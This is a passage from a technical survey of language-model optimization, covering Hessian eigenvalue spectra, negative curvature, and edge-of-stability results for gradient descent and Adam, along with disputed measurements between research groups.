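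Granziol and Juarev timed one finite-difference product for Qwen-0.6B at 2.2 seconds on eight GPUs, using 160 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At that rate, 100 products over 10 million tokens would take just under four hours, and 1,200 products nearly two days. The other operations in Lanczos added less than 2% to the running time in their tests. For a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, a product took 22 seconds on eight GPUs, compared with 90 seconds using HessFormer, an earlier tool by Granziol and others.

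They also applied the method to OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, the largest language model for which anyone has published a Hessian spectrum. They could run only 10 Lanczos steps, on sequences of 64 tokens, without reorthogonalization. Skipping reorthogonalization probably did little harm, because ghost eigenvalues appear only after a Ritz value has converged. But by the rule of thumb, 10 steps resolve eigenvalues only down to a hundredth of the largest, or a twenty-fifth if large negative eigenvalues halve the effective number of steps. This can be enough to roughly estimate the most extreme eigenvalues, provided they are well separated from the others. It cannot show how many large eigenvalues there are or what the spectrum looks like near zero, because 10 steps give only 10 Ritz values to approximate 120 billion eigenvalues.

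Even the extreme eigenvalues are uncertain. Granziol and Juarev report extremely large negative eigenvalues, but a small text sample makes negative eigenvalues look larger in magnitude than they are. Rounding may also distort the result. A unit vector spread evenly over 120 billion weights has entries of about $3\times10^{-6}$, so their step size $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-4}$ changes a typical weight by $3\times10^{-10}$. Neighboring 32-bit numbers around 0.01 are $9\times10^{-10}$ apart, so for a weight of that size the change would be lost to rounding. Their error formula covers rounding in the gradients but not in the shifted weights. They call the plot only indicative. It shows that the computation can run at this scale, but it is weak evidence about the model's curvature.

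Existing software provides most of the code needed for models up to a few billion weights. PyHessian, a PyTorch package from 2020, implements power iteration and stochastic Lanczos quadrature. The code for *Learning Rate Matters* builds on PyHessian and the newer LLM-Hessian. Curvlinops, also for PyTorch, represents the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix as linear operators, so standard eigenvalue solvers can work with them without storing either matrix. Meterez and colleagues have published the code and data for their 1,200-step runs.

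## What does the full spectrum of a language model's Hessian look like?

A language model's Hessian has as many eigenvalues as the model has weights, and the largest is called the sharpness. The others differ in size by factors of a million or more, and some are negative. Researchers first measured such spectra in image classifiers, and only part of the pattern they found also appears in language models.

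### The pattern from image classifiers

Between 2016 and 2020, Levent Sagun, Behrooz Ghorbani, Vardan Papyan and their colleagues measured the Hessian spectra of image classifiers. According to Meterez and colleagues' summary of this work, the eigenvalues separate into a bulk and roughly one outlier per class. The bulk lies near zero, so the loss of a ten-class classifier curves strongly in about ten directions and is almost flat in the rest.

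The usual explanation involves neural collapse, in which a classifier's internal representations of all the images in one class become nearly identical late in training. The images' contributions to the Hessian then point in nearly the same direction and add up to produce one large eigenvalue for the class.

In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) instead explains the clusters by symmetry. A small change to the network or its data can make the Hessian highly symmetric, with many exactly equal eigenvalues. Undoing the change breaks the symmetry and splits these eigenvalues into a bulk and outliers. He works this out in detail for three-layer networks and also applies it to transformers, the design behind most language models.

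### A head the size of the vocabulary

A language model is a classifier too, with one class for every token in its vocabulary, so if the rule held, it would have thousands of outliers. Meterez and colleagues could check this because their 1,200-step Lanczos runs resolved far more of the spectrum than earlier work had. Their model had 168 million weights and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. When they trained it with 1 or 64 sequences per batch, the spectrum split at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The eigenvalues above the split, which they call the head, make up only one in 20,000 of all the eigenvalues.

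They used a single vocabulary size, so they did not show that the split moves when the vocabulary changes. A second piece of evidence is which layers the head's eigenvectors lie in. An eigenvector of length one has one entry per weight, and the squares of its entries add up to one, so a layer's share of the eigenvector is the sum of the squares for that layer's weights. For example, if the entries are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first two belong to the same layer, that layer's share is $0.81+0.09=90\%$.

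The head's eigenvectors lie largely in the unembedding layer, the matrix that turns the model's final internal state into a score for each token. This layer has $8{,}192\times1{,}024$ weights, or 5% of the total, so only about 5% of a random direction would lie there. The head also has the expected number of eigenvalues. Together, these two findings are good evidence that the head is the language-model version of the classifier's outliers.

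The effect disappears with 1,024 sequences per batch. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam's rescaling. At small batch sizes, noise dominates the squared gradients that Adam averages, and this noise is larger for weights with more curvature. Dividing by the square root of the average turns a curvature of $\lambda$ into roughly $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so a ratio of 10,000 between two curvatures shrinks to 100. They argue that Adam can remove these differences in curvature completely at large batch sizes, because neural collapse makes the curvature of the unembedding layer line up with individual weights.

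### The power-law tail

Below the head, the eigenvalues shrink steadily. If $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th largest, they roughly follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}.$$

Meterez and colleagues fitted $\alpha\approx0.96$ for the Gauss-Newton matrix and $\alpha\approx0.65$ for the Hessian. Between the 100,000th eigenvalue and the millionth, the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues therefore fall by a factor of about 9 and the Hessian eigenvalues by a factor of about 4.5. The two matrices differ by a term that involves the curvature of the network, so the gap between the exponents shows that this term matters in the tail. In the head, the two spectra agree well, except for the preconditioned matrices at the largest batch size.

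The exponents hardly depend on batch size or on whether the matrix includes Adam's rescaling. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, the curves nearly coincide between ranks $10^5$ and $10^7$ once they are multiplied by constants. Adam therefore changes the head of the spectrum much more than the shape of the tail.

The "tail" here consists of fairly large eigenvalues. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) estimates that the Lanczos runs resolved only about the top 2% of eigenvalues, and even extending the count to rank $10^7$ covers just 6%. It is unclear whether the power law continues through the other 94% or more, which have the weakest curvature.

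The eigenvectors in the resolved tail seem to spread over all types of layer in proportion to the number of weights in each type. This could partly be an effect of the method, because in a crowded part of the spectrum, each vector that Lanczos returns is a mixture of many eigenvectors. The mixture would look just as even if each true eigenvector lay in a single layer, with different eigenvectors in different layers.

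Meterez and colleagues measured the spectrum at 10%, 50% and 100% of training. Its broad shape did not change significantly between the last two measurements, while the learning rate decayed along a cosine. But a doubling of one eigenvalue would barely show on a plot that spans six orders of magnitude, and the team reports that curvature began to grow again as the learning rate fell.

### Differences between parameter blocks

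Two models can have similar full spectra even when their curvature is distributed very differently. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers, including GPT-2 with 125 million weights, with convolutional networks for images. In both, the spectrum was nearly symmetric around zero before training. During training, most of the negative eigenvalues disappeared, leaving a bulk and some outliers.

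The difference appeared when they computed a separate spectrum for each block of weights, such as the embedding matrix or the query, key and value matrices used in attention. They compared the spectra of pairs of blocks using a version of the Jensen-Shannon distance between distributions. On their scale, the average distance before training was about 0.1 for two convolutional networks, 53 for BERT and 83 for GPT-2. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses one learning rate for every block, performed worse relative to Adam when the average distance was larger.

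When Zhang and colleagues started from pretrained GPT-2 weights and measured on fine-tuning data, the number was only 19. They conclude that blocks tend to become more alike during pretraining. The GPT-2 comparison changes the text as well as the weights, but they saw the same trend during the training of an image transformer.

Zhang (2026) reports in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, a later summary of his thesis, that the Hessian also becomes nearly block-diagonal during training, meaning the curvature between different blocks becomes small. He and his colleagues used this structure to design Adam-mini, an optimizer that halves Adam's memory use without losing performance.

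It is doubtful that the near-block-diagonal picture holds for whole language models. The 2024 paper illustrates it with a network of eight neurons and explains it with a two-class example, in which the Hessian entries linking two neurons contain the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. When $p$ is 0.99, this factor is only about 0.01, which makes those entries small. Language models rarely assign such a high probability to the next token. A loss of 2.5 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.08, for which the factor is about 0.075.

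The 94% error that Granziol and Juarev found when they ignored curvature between the layers of Qwen-0.6B is also evidence against it. With 28 layers, there are 27 times as many entries between layers as within them. By a rough calculation, if entries between layers were half the typical size of those within layers, they would produce such an error and a cosine similarity of about 0.34 between the approximate and true products, close to the measured 0.31. So the links between layers are individually weaker than those within layers, but much stronger in total.

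The second test, on a 1.3-billion-weight coding model, is less convincing. It gave an error of 121% and a similarity near zero. With an exact Hessian and random vectors, the within-layer and between-layer parts are unrelated on average, so leaving one out should rarely cause an error above 100%. Numerical noise probably contributed to the error in this test.

### Negative eigenvalues and the edge of convexity

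A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downward along the corresponding eigenvector, but the loss can be level at a point and still curve downward, as at the top of a hill. Granziol and Juarev interpret the large negative eigenvalues of OpenAI's 120-billion-weight model as directions of steep descent, and hence as a sign that the model had not memorized the text, but the eigenvalues alone don't show how steep the loss is.

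*Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (2019) studied these directions in earlier networks and found that they need different step sizes from directions of positive curvature. For language models, Cai and colleagues introduced a measure called saddleness,

$$\nu=\frac{\max(0,\,-\lambda_{\min})}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. If these are −5 and 100, the saddleness is 0.05. If they are −5 and 4, it is 1.25. A convex loss, which curves upward or is straight in every direction, has a saddleness of zero. For models trained with Adam, Cai and colleagues use the eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian plus the weight-decay constant.

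They describe training as at the edge of convexity when $\lambda_{\min}$ is negative but the saddleness is small, and they use 0.1 as the limit in their experiments. Even slight negative curvature makes the quadratic approximation inaccurate over long stretches of training. In plain gradient descent on the quadratic, each step multiplies the distance from the quadratic's stationary point along the eigenvector of $\lambda_{\min}$ by $1+\eta|\lambda_{\min}|$. If that factor is 1.01, the distance doubles about every 70 steps. Halving the learning rate raises this to about 139 steps. Real training does not diverge in this way because the true loss stops following the quadratic.

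Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs of models with 43 to 787 million weights. They report that saddleness generally stays below 0.1 after warmup, but this depends on the learning rate. In a sweep over three larger model sizes, 79 of 90 checkpoints met the edge-of-convexity criterion at the three lowest peak learning rates. Only 29 of 50 did at the next-higher rates reported for the two smaller of these models. Saddleness exceeded 0.7 at some checkpoints in the sweep. The best learning rate for the 787-million-weight model was 0.0025, twice the highest rate included in the 79-of-90 count.

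Negative curvature also changed with the learning-rate schedule. In runs of the smallest model, $-\lambda_{\min}$ was about 850 during the stable stage. It fell to between 56 and 540 once the learning rate was below half its peak, while saddleness dropped from about 0.09 to 0.03 or less.

### Two conflicting measurements

Meterez and colleagues found much stronger negative curvature in the preconditioned Hessian. Both groups used Adam, a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and, in some runs, batches of 1,024 sequences, so these cannot explain the disagreement. Their measurements differed in other ways:

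| | Cai and colleagues | Meterez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of $\lambda_{\min}$ | Stochastic power iteration with a new mini-batch at each of 50 or 100 steps | 1,200 Lanczos steps on a sample of 10 million tokens |
| Text | Sequences with rare tokens removed | No such filter reported for the spectra |
| Rescaling | Adam's factors, plus a weight-decay constant of 0.1 | Adam's factors and layer-specific learning-rate multipliers, no weight decay |
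| Saddleness | Mostly below 0.1 after warmup | About 1 with 64 sequences per batch, well above 1 with 1,024 |

The weight-decay constant adds only 0.1 to eigenvalues in the hundreds, so it has almost no direct effect. The layer multipliers could matter more. Saddleness is a ratio of eigenvalues that may belong to different layers, so it changes if a multiplier enlarges one layer's curvature relative to another's.

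The estimators also err in different directions. Lanczos on a fixed sample gives an estimate of $\lambda_{\min}$ that is too negative on average. Meterez and colleagues' comparison of sample sizes cannot rule out this bias, because it uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues.

Stochastic power iteration can miss negative curvature if its starting vector has no component along the corresponding eigenvector. Even a small component would probably be enough to detect curvature as strong as Meterez and colleagues report. If $\lambda_{\min}=-\lambda_{\max}$ and the search range extends to $\lambda_{\max}$, a trial for a saddleness of 0.1 would multiply the component by up to 1.45 per step, or about 100 million over 50 steps.

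That calculation assumes that the negative curvature is present in most mini-batches, but Meterez and colleagues propose an explanation under which it may not be. The eigenvectors of their large negative eigenvalues lie almost entirely in the first weight matrices of the MLP blocks, which feed the blocks' neurons. They suspect that the cause is nearly dead neurons, which respond to almost no text. Such a neuron would have the same effect as a rare word. Adam's factors for its weights would fall toward zero, so any text in the measurement sample that activated it would produce very large preconditioned curvature.

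This could reconcile the two results. Removing sequences with rare tokens may also remove much of the text that activates these neurons, and 50 to 100 random mini-batches could contain too little of what remains to show the growth. The low saddleness would then describe the model's curvature on ordinary text, while the large negative eigenvalues would come from a small number of neglected neurons. This hypothesis doesn't explain why saddleness also rises at high learning rates. One could test it directly by running both estimators on the same checkpoint, with and without the text filter, and then repeating the measurement with these neurons left out.

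### Fine-tuning does not follow the classifier pattern

Schioppa tracked the unrescaled Hessian while fine-tuning RoBERTa and GPT-2 Large to classify pairs of sentences into three classes, and BART to summarize news articles. He tested two claims from the image-classifier literature: that negative eigenvalues gradually disappear, and that a task with $K$ classes produces $K-1$ outliers.

The first held for GPT-2 Large and BART. Their saddleness, the ratio of the largest negative eigenvalue to the largest positive one, shrank over time, while RoBERTa's stayed higher. The second failed for RoBERTa, which had six outliers instead of two on a three-class task. Schioppa counted an eigenvalue as an outlier if it was more than 20% of the largest, so the count depends on that threshold.

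The gradient also lay mostly outside the outlier directions, which held 35% of it for GPT-2 Large, 27% for RoBERTa and 8% for BART. These shares were smaller than those in earlier studies of smaller networks. The extra outliers may arise because fine-tuning starts from a model that already has curvature from pretraining, in which case the number of classes in the new task need not determine the spectrum.

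### What the largest eigenvalue leaves out

Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, can change a lot with the sum of all the eigenvalues barely changing. That sum determines how much a small random change to the weights raises the loss on average. In a simplified spectrum with $\lambda_i=1/i$ for three million eigenvalues, close to the fitted Gauss-Newton tail, the sum is about 15.5. Doubling the largest eigenvalue doubles the sharpness but raises the sum by only 6%. The tail could also flatten or steepen without affecting the sharpness.

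The tail also contains most of the remaining possible reduction in loss. In the quadratic approximation, moving to the minimum along eigenvector $u_i$ lowers the loss by $(g^{\top}u_i)^2/(2\lambda_i)$. Meterez and colleagues found that at the end of training, for the preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix, this quantity fell with rank only as $i^{-0.1}$ to $i^{-0.2}$. Ranks $10^6$ to $10^7$ contain ten times as many eigenvectors as ranks $10^5$ to $10^6$, so they account for six to eight times as much of the possible reduction in loss. Training can make steady progress in these directions without changing the sharpness.

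The largest eigenvalue can also reflect different parts of the model in different runs. Meterez and colleagues measured preconditioned Hessians and found that the largest eigenvalues came mainly from the unembedding layer at small batch sizes and from the MLP blocks at 1,024 sequences per batch. A rise in preconditioned sharpness could therefore come from the output layer in one run and from a few nearly dead MLP neurons in another. Power iteration and Lanczos both give the top eigenvector with the eigenvalue, so checking which layers the eigenvector lies in takes almost no extra compute.

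## Does pretraining run at the largest learning rate its curvature allows?

In the language models tested so far, pretraining mostly does run at the largest learning rate its curvature allows, to within about a factor of two. This happens without anyone aiming for it, because curvature tends to rise during training until the learning rate in use is about the largest that is stable under the local quadratic approximation of the loss. The evidence covers models with up to about a billion weights, and the two groups with the most direct tests disagree about small batches.

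### The limit for gradient descent

Take a loss with a single weight, $L=\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, whose curvature is $\lambda$ everywhere. The slope at $x$ is $\lambda x$, so a step of gradient descent gives

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x-\eta\lambda x=(1-\eta\lambda)\,x .$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\lambda=10$ and a starting distance of 1:

| Learning rate $\eta$ | Multiplier $1-\eta\lambda$ | Distance after 10 steps | Distance after 50 steps |
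|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.20 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |

A negative multiplier means that each step jumps over the minimum. At a learning rate of 0.19 it lands 10% closer than before, and at 0.21 it lands 10% further away. At exactly 0.2, $x$ jumps to $-x$ and back, and the loss stays the same. The distance shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means

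$$\lambda<\frac{2}{\eta}.$$

In a quadratic loss with many weights, the distance from the minimum along each eigenvector evolves separately, so the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate. The toy loss $50x^2+0.5y^2$, with eigenvalues 100 and 1, diverges at any learning rate above 0.02. Even at 0.019, the distance along the flat direction shrinks by only 1.9% per step and takes 36 steps to halve. A smaller learning rate would slow this further, which is a good reason to train close to the limit.

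### The limit for Adam

Adam is harder to analyze because it keeps changing the factors by which it divides each weight's step. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, approximated it by freezing these factors at their current values. Let $\lambda$ now be an eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, $\beta_1$ the share of the old running average of gradients $m$ that Adam keeps at each step, and $\gamma$ the weight-decay coefficient. Along the matching eigenvector, one step is

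$$m'=\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\lambda x,\qquad x'=x-\eta m'-\eta\gamma x .$$

At the limit, $x$ and $m$ flip sign at every step and keep their size. Setting $m'=-m$ in the left equation gives $m'=\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\lambda x$. Putting this and $x'=-x$ into the right equation and solving for $\lambda$ gives the largest stable value,

$$\lambda=\left(\frac{2}{\eta}-\gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}.$$

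For $\eta=3\times10^{-4}$ and the usual $\beta_1=0.9$, $2/\eta$ is 6,667 and the fraction is 19, so the limit without weight decay is about 126,667, or $38/\eta$. A typical weight decay of 0.1 lowers it by only 1.9.

The factor is 19 because the running average shrinks a gradient that flips sign at every step to a nineteenth of its size but leaves a gradient that keeps its direction at full size. Momentum therefore reduces the zigzag across the steep direction without slowing progress along the flat ones.

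Published limits can look ten times smaller because some versions of momentum omit the factor $1-\beta_1$, which makes their steps ten times as large for the same $\eta$. In that convention, *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) derives a limit of $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, or $3.8/\eta$ for $\beta=0.9$. It gives a limit of only about $1.36/\eta$ for Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient a little ahead of the current weights.

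### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

The 2021 experiments showed that neural networks tend to reach the limit even when nobody tunes them to do so. Cohen and colleagues trained small image classifiers by gradient descent on the full training set, which eliminated mini-batch noise. In one run, they kept the learning rate so low that sharpness never reached the limit of 600, and sharpness rose throughout training except for a brief dip at the start. This rise, called progressive sharpening, also occurred in a larger network called VGG, where sharpness increased from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when they trained it with practically infinitesimal steps.

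They wrote that they did not know why progressive sharpening happens. One contributing effect appears in a model with two weights whose output is the product $ab$. Suppose the target is 1 and the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. As training moves the weights from $a=b=0.1$ to $a=b=1$, sharpness falls from 0.99 to 0.5 and then rises to 2. The larger $b$ is, the more a change in $a$ moves the output, and vice versa, so growing weights make the loss curve more sharply. The layers of a real network multiply each other's effects in a similar way, but that doesn't explain a rise of several hundredfold. Progressive sharpening was weaker in wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks.

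With the cross-entropy loss, which language models also use, sharpness dropped again at the very end of training, because the loss becomes flatter as a function of the model's outputs when the model is nearly certain of the right answer. Language models are rarely that certain about the next token, so this drop probably matters little in pretraining.

At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit $2/\eta$ is 200. When sharpness crossed 200, the weights began to oscillate more and more widely along the top eigenvector, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But the run did not diverge, and the loss kept falling unevenly while sharpness stayed at or just above 200. This regime is called the edge of stability. In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000. Sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped near the new limit of 300, which shows that the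 learning rate had been holding it down to about $2/\eta$.

Training below the edge is possible but slow. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at a learning rate low enough to stay below the edge and 1,000 steps at a higher one.

In 2022, Cohen and colleagues found the same with Adam on full batches. They varied the learning rate and both of Adam's averaging coefficients, and the preconditioned sharpness settled near the predicted limit each time, except at extremely low learning rates, where it sometimes stopped rising before reaching the limit. Plain sharpness usually kept rising. When they repeated the training with Adam's factors frozen, plain sharpness mostly stopped rising at the edge, so the changing factors had allowed it to continue.

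*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) describes the feedback behind this. Oscillations enlarge the squared gradients that Adam averages. Adam then takes smaller steps in the oscillating direction, which makes the current curvature stable again. In a simplified optimizer with one average $v$ for all weights and no momentum, the limit on plain sharpness is $2\sqrt v/\eta$, so quadrupling $v$ doubles the limit. Plain sharpness therefore has no fixed limit under Adam, and only the preconditioned sharpness can show how close a model is to the edge of stability.

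### Self-stabilization

Training on a quadratic loss would diverge above the limit, because its curvature is constant. The curvature of a real loss changes with the weights, and the third-order term of the Taylor expansion describes that change. According to Meterez and colleagues, Alex Damian and co-workers used this term to explain why training at the edge of stability does not diverge, and called the effect self-stabilization.

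Let $S$ be the sharpness, $\nabla S$ its gradient with respect to the weights, and $x$ the displacement along the top eigenvector. The third-order term adds $\tfrac12x^2\nabla S$ to the gradient of the loss. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so this term moves the weights toward lower sharpness, whichever side of the valley they are on. Over one step, sharpness changes by roughly

$$\Delta S\approx\eta\left(-\nabla L\cdot\nabla S-\tfrac12x^2\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2\right),$$

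where $\nabla L$ is the gradient without the oscillation. The product $-\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ is positive when the moves that lower the loss also raise sharpness, and this is progressive sharpening. The other term is never positive and grows with the square of the swings.

The loss $\tfrac12yx^2-\tfrac12y$ has both effects. Its curvature along $x$ is $y$, and raising $y$ lowers the loss as long as $x$ is small. At a learning rate of 0.2, the limit is $y=10$, and each step gives

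$$x\leftarrow(1-0.2y)\,x,\qquad y\leftarrow y+0.1\,(1-x^2).$$

While $x$ is near zero, the curvature $y$ rises by 0.1 per step. Once $y$ passes 10, the swings in $x$ begin to grow. When the swings reach 1, the curvature stops rising, and when they reach 2, it falls by 0.3 per step. Once the curvature is below 10, the swings shrink and the curvature can start rising again. A quadratic approximation computed at $y=10.5$ would keep the curvature fixed at that value and predict that the swings grow by 10% per step forever.

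In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built another simple function with this behavior and rigorously analyzed why gradient descent on it ends with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$.

Sharpness can also stay above the limit when several directions oscillate together, as in the small transformer that Farid trained. The curvature along the optimizer's step still equaled $2/\eta$. A step $-\eta g$ changes the loss by about $-\eta\lVert g\rVert^2+\tfrac12\eta^2g^{\top}Hg$, which is zero when the curvature along the step, $g^{\top}Hg/\lVert g\rVert^2$, is $2/\eta$. So a sharpness slightly above $2/\eta$ doesn't indicate that a run is about to fail.

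### How mini-batch noise moves the limit

Pretraining computes each gradient on a mini-batch, and the curvature differs from one mini-batch to the next. Suppose that it has mean $\lambda$ and variance $\sigma^2/B$ along some direction, where $B$ is the number of sequences in the batch. The multiplier $1-\eta\lambda$ is then random, and the average squared distance from the minimum grows or shrinks by the factor

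$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B}$$

at each step. Noise in the gradient itself adds some jitter but doesn't affect whether the distance blows up. The factor is below one if

$$\eta<\frac{2\lambda}{\lambda^2+\sigma^2/B}.$$

With $\lambda=10$ and $\sigma=40$, the largest stable learning rates are:

| Batch size | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stable $\eta$ | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.197 | 0.200 |

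At small batch sizes, the largest stable learning rate is almost proportional to the batch size, so stability depends mainly on the ratio $\eta/B$. A run at this limit is at a stochastic edge and could become unstable if the batch shrank while the learning rate stayed the same. At large batch sizes, the noise averages out and the limit is close to $2/\lambda$. A run at this limit is at the deterministic edge, and a larger batch would not make it more stable.

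This calculation concerns the average squared distance, which a few extreme runs can dominate. Meterez and colleagues give an example with a learning rate of 1 and two losses, $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\tfrac32\theta^2$, of which each step uses one at random. Their curvatures are 1 and 3, so a step multiplies $\theta$ by either 0 or −2. A run that starts at $\theta=1$ has a 1/1,024 chance of being nonzero after 10 steps, in which case $\theta=1{,}024$. The average of $\theta^2$ after 10 steps is therefore $1{,}024^2/1{,}024=1{,}024$, and it doubles at every step even though nearly every run has reached zero and stays there.

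Such a process is unstable in the mean-square sense but stable in the Lyapunov sense. Lyapunov stability is based on the average logarithm of the distance and describes a typical run. The distinction matters in experiments because they can only run a few seeds. If a learning rate and batch size are stable together in the mean-square sense, halving both is also stable, because $\eta/B$ stays the same and $\eta$ falls. Meterez and colleagues found settings in their language models where halving both made a stable run unstable. They suggest that some stretches of training are stable for a typical run but not in the mean-square sense.

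### Thousands of checkpoints at different learning rates

Noise, momentum and Adam's rescaling all affect the learning-rate limit, so comparing a measured eigenvalue with a formula is not enough. Cai and colleagues instead simulated training at each checkpoint, freezing Adam's rescaling factors and replacing the loss on every mini-batch with its quadratic approximation at that checkpoint. Negative curvature would make this simulation diverge at any learning rate, so they added a penalty just strong enough to cancel the negative curvature.

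They then repeated the simulation with the same mini-batches, multiplying the training learning rate by a different factor each time. They counted a run as exploding if the weights moved a distance of $10^5$ in Adam's rescaled units. The critical factor is the smallest factor that made the run explode. A critical factor of 1 means that the model was training exactly at the limit, and they counted anything from 0.9 to 1.1 as the edge of stability. At one checkpoint they also varied the strength of the penalty. The sharp change from bounded to exploding runs appeared at the estimated strength, about 408, and at 600, but not without a penalty.

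They did this at each of their more than 3,000 checkpoints. The most informative results come from the sweep over eight peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.04, with ten checkpoints per run, all from the stable stage of the schedule:

| Weights | Lower peak learning rates | Critical factor 0.9 to 1.2 | Higher peak learning rates | Critical factor below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 million | 0.0003 to 0.01 | 51 of 60 checkpoints | 0.02 and 0.04 | 19 of 20 checkpoints |
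| 344 million | 0.0003 to 0.005 | 43 of 50 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 26 of 30 |
| 787 million | 0.0003 to 0.00125 | 29 of 30 | 0.0025 to 0.04 | 44 of 50 |

Under the stricter range of 0.9 to 1.1, 85 of the 140 checkpoints at the lower learning rates were at the edge. For the smallest of the three models, the critical factor mostly stayed close to 1 across a 32-fold range of learning rates. The curvature must have adapted to the learning rate, as in the image classifiers. If the model and its data alone fixed the curvature, the critical factor would also have varied 32-fold.

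At the higher learning rates, training exceeded the limit. With a peak of 0.04, the critical learning rate averaged only about a tenth of the one in use, and the final loss was worse. But exceeding the limit somewhat was not harmful. The best peak learning rate for the 787-million-weight model, 0.0025, was among these higher rates, and the counts in the table imply that at least four of that run's ten checkpoints had a critical factor below 0.9. The limit is therefore only a rough guide to the best learning rate.

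Training left the edge when the learning rate fell far enough. In runs of a model with 43 million weights, Cai and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.002 to 60% of that value in one step. If the critical learning rate had not changed, the critical factor would have risen from about 1 to 1.67. Its median after the cut was 1.3, so rising curvature had offset part of the cut, but training was not back at the edge at any later checkpoint. After a cut to 30%, there were 35 checkpoints out of 41 at which none of the factors they tried caused an explosion. After a cut to 70%, the result depended on the peak learning rate. Training was at the edge at 26 of the 36 later checkpoints with a peak of 0.008, at 7 with a peak of 0.004 and at none with a peak of 0.0005.

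The edge also disappeared at small batches. With 512 or 1,024 sequences per batch, the 43-million-weight model stayed near the edge for most of training. With 256, it was near the edge only at the first checkpoints, and from step 3,600 on, no factor caused an explosion. The batch size at which the edge appeared differed between five text datasets and correlated strongly (0.95) with the critical batch size, defined as the largest batch whose final loss is within 0.3% of the best. Five datasets are few for such a claim. The abstract of an earlier workshop version called the relation linear and mentioned models of up to 1.7 billion weights, while the October 2026 abstract reports only a positive correlation and models of up to 787 million.

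### Varying the batch size as well

Meterez and colleagues suspected that small batches had a separate stability limit, caused by noise. At 10%, 50% and 100% of training, they replaced the loss of their 168-million-weight model with a local quadratic approximation and trained on that, with Adam's factors frozen. They used the Gauss-Newton matrix, so there was no negative curvature to cancel. They multiplied the learning rate and the batch size independently by 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 and 4, and repeated each combination with ten random orders of the data. Each run continued for 10% of the training tokens or until the loss reached 100.

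They first had to remove the 1% of sequences with the largest preconditioned curvature. Without this step, a single rare token or rarely active neuron could cause a spike, and nearly every setting diverged. Their result therefore describes stability on the other 99% of sequences.

In the models trained with 1 or 64 sequences per batch, doubling the learning rate had about the same effect on stability as halving the batch size, which indicates a stochastic edge. In the model trained with 1,024 sequences per batch, the boundary between stable and unstable runs was at a fixed learning rate, which indicates a deterministic edge. This held for runs with a cosine schedule. With a constant learning rate, the 1,024-sequence model was near both edges.

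The actual training settings were sometimes on the unstable side, but half the learning rate was always stable. Meterez and colleagues conclude that, at every batch size, most of training takes place within a factor of two of an edge. Their grid was spaced in factors of two, so they could not locate the edge more precisely.

### Steps or tokens

For small batches, this conclusion conflicts with that of Cai and colleagues. Meterez and colleagues attribute the conflict to the length of Cai and colleagues' simulations, which ran for the same number of steps at every batch size, 50 for the smallest model and 25 for the others. With a batch of 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 50 steps process 13 million tokens. The runs of Meterez and colleagues processed up to 300 million tokens, which is 286 steps at their largest batch size and about 293,000 steps at a batch size of one.

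Fifty steps are enough to detect a deterministic stability limit. Under the Adam equations above, with $\beta_1=0.9$ and no weight decay, a learning rate 2% over the limit makes the oscillation grow by 26% per step, or about 100,000-fold in 50 steps.

A stochastic instability can grow far more slowly. Suppose $\eta\lambda$ is 0.001 at the stochastic edge of a very small batch. Even at twice that learning rate, the average squared distance grows by only 0.4% per step, according to the formula for mini-batch noise. The typical distance rises by about 10% in 50 steps, so this setting would look stable in a 50-step simulation. Growing 100,000-fold takes around 5,800 steps, though that is only 6 million tokens at a batch size of one.

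The objection is therefore sound in principle, but nobody has shown that it explains the change Cai and colleagues saw between batches of 512 and 256 sequences. It is more plausible because they lowered the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so $\eta/B$ was about 1.4 times as high at 256 as at 512. That should have brought training closer to a stochastic edge.

The October 2026 version of the paper does not settle the question. It still uses 50 or 25 steps and does not cite Meterez and colleagues, though its definition of the edge includes mini-batch noise. Its error bound for an idealized simulation has a term that shrinks only as the number of steps grows. Rerunning the 256-sequence checkpoints for many more steps would test the question directly.

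Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Cai and colleagues would classify a checkpoint with a critical factor of 1.5 as off the edge, while Meterez and colleagues would describe it as within a factor of two of the edge. The two groups agree about large batches at a steady learning rate.

### Muon

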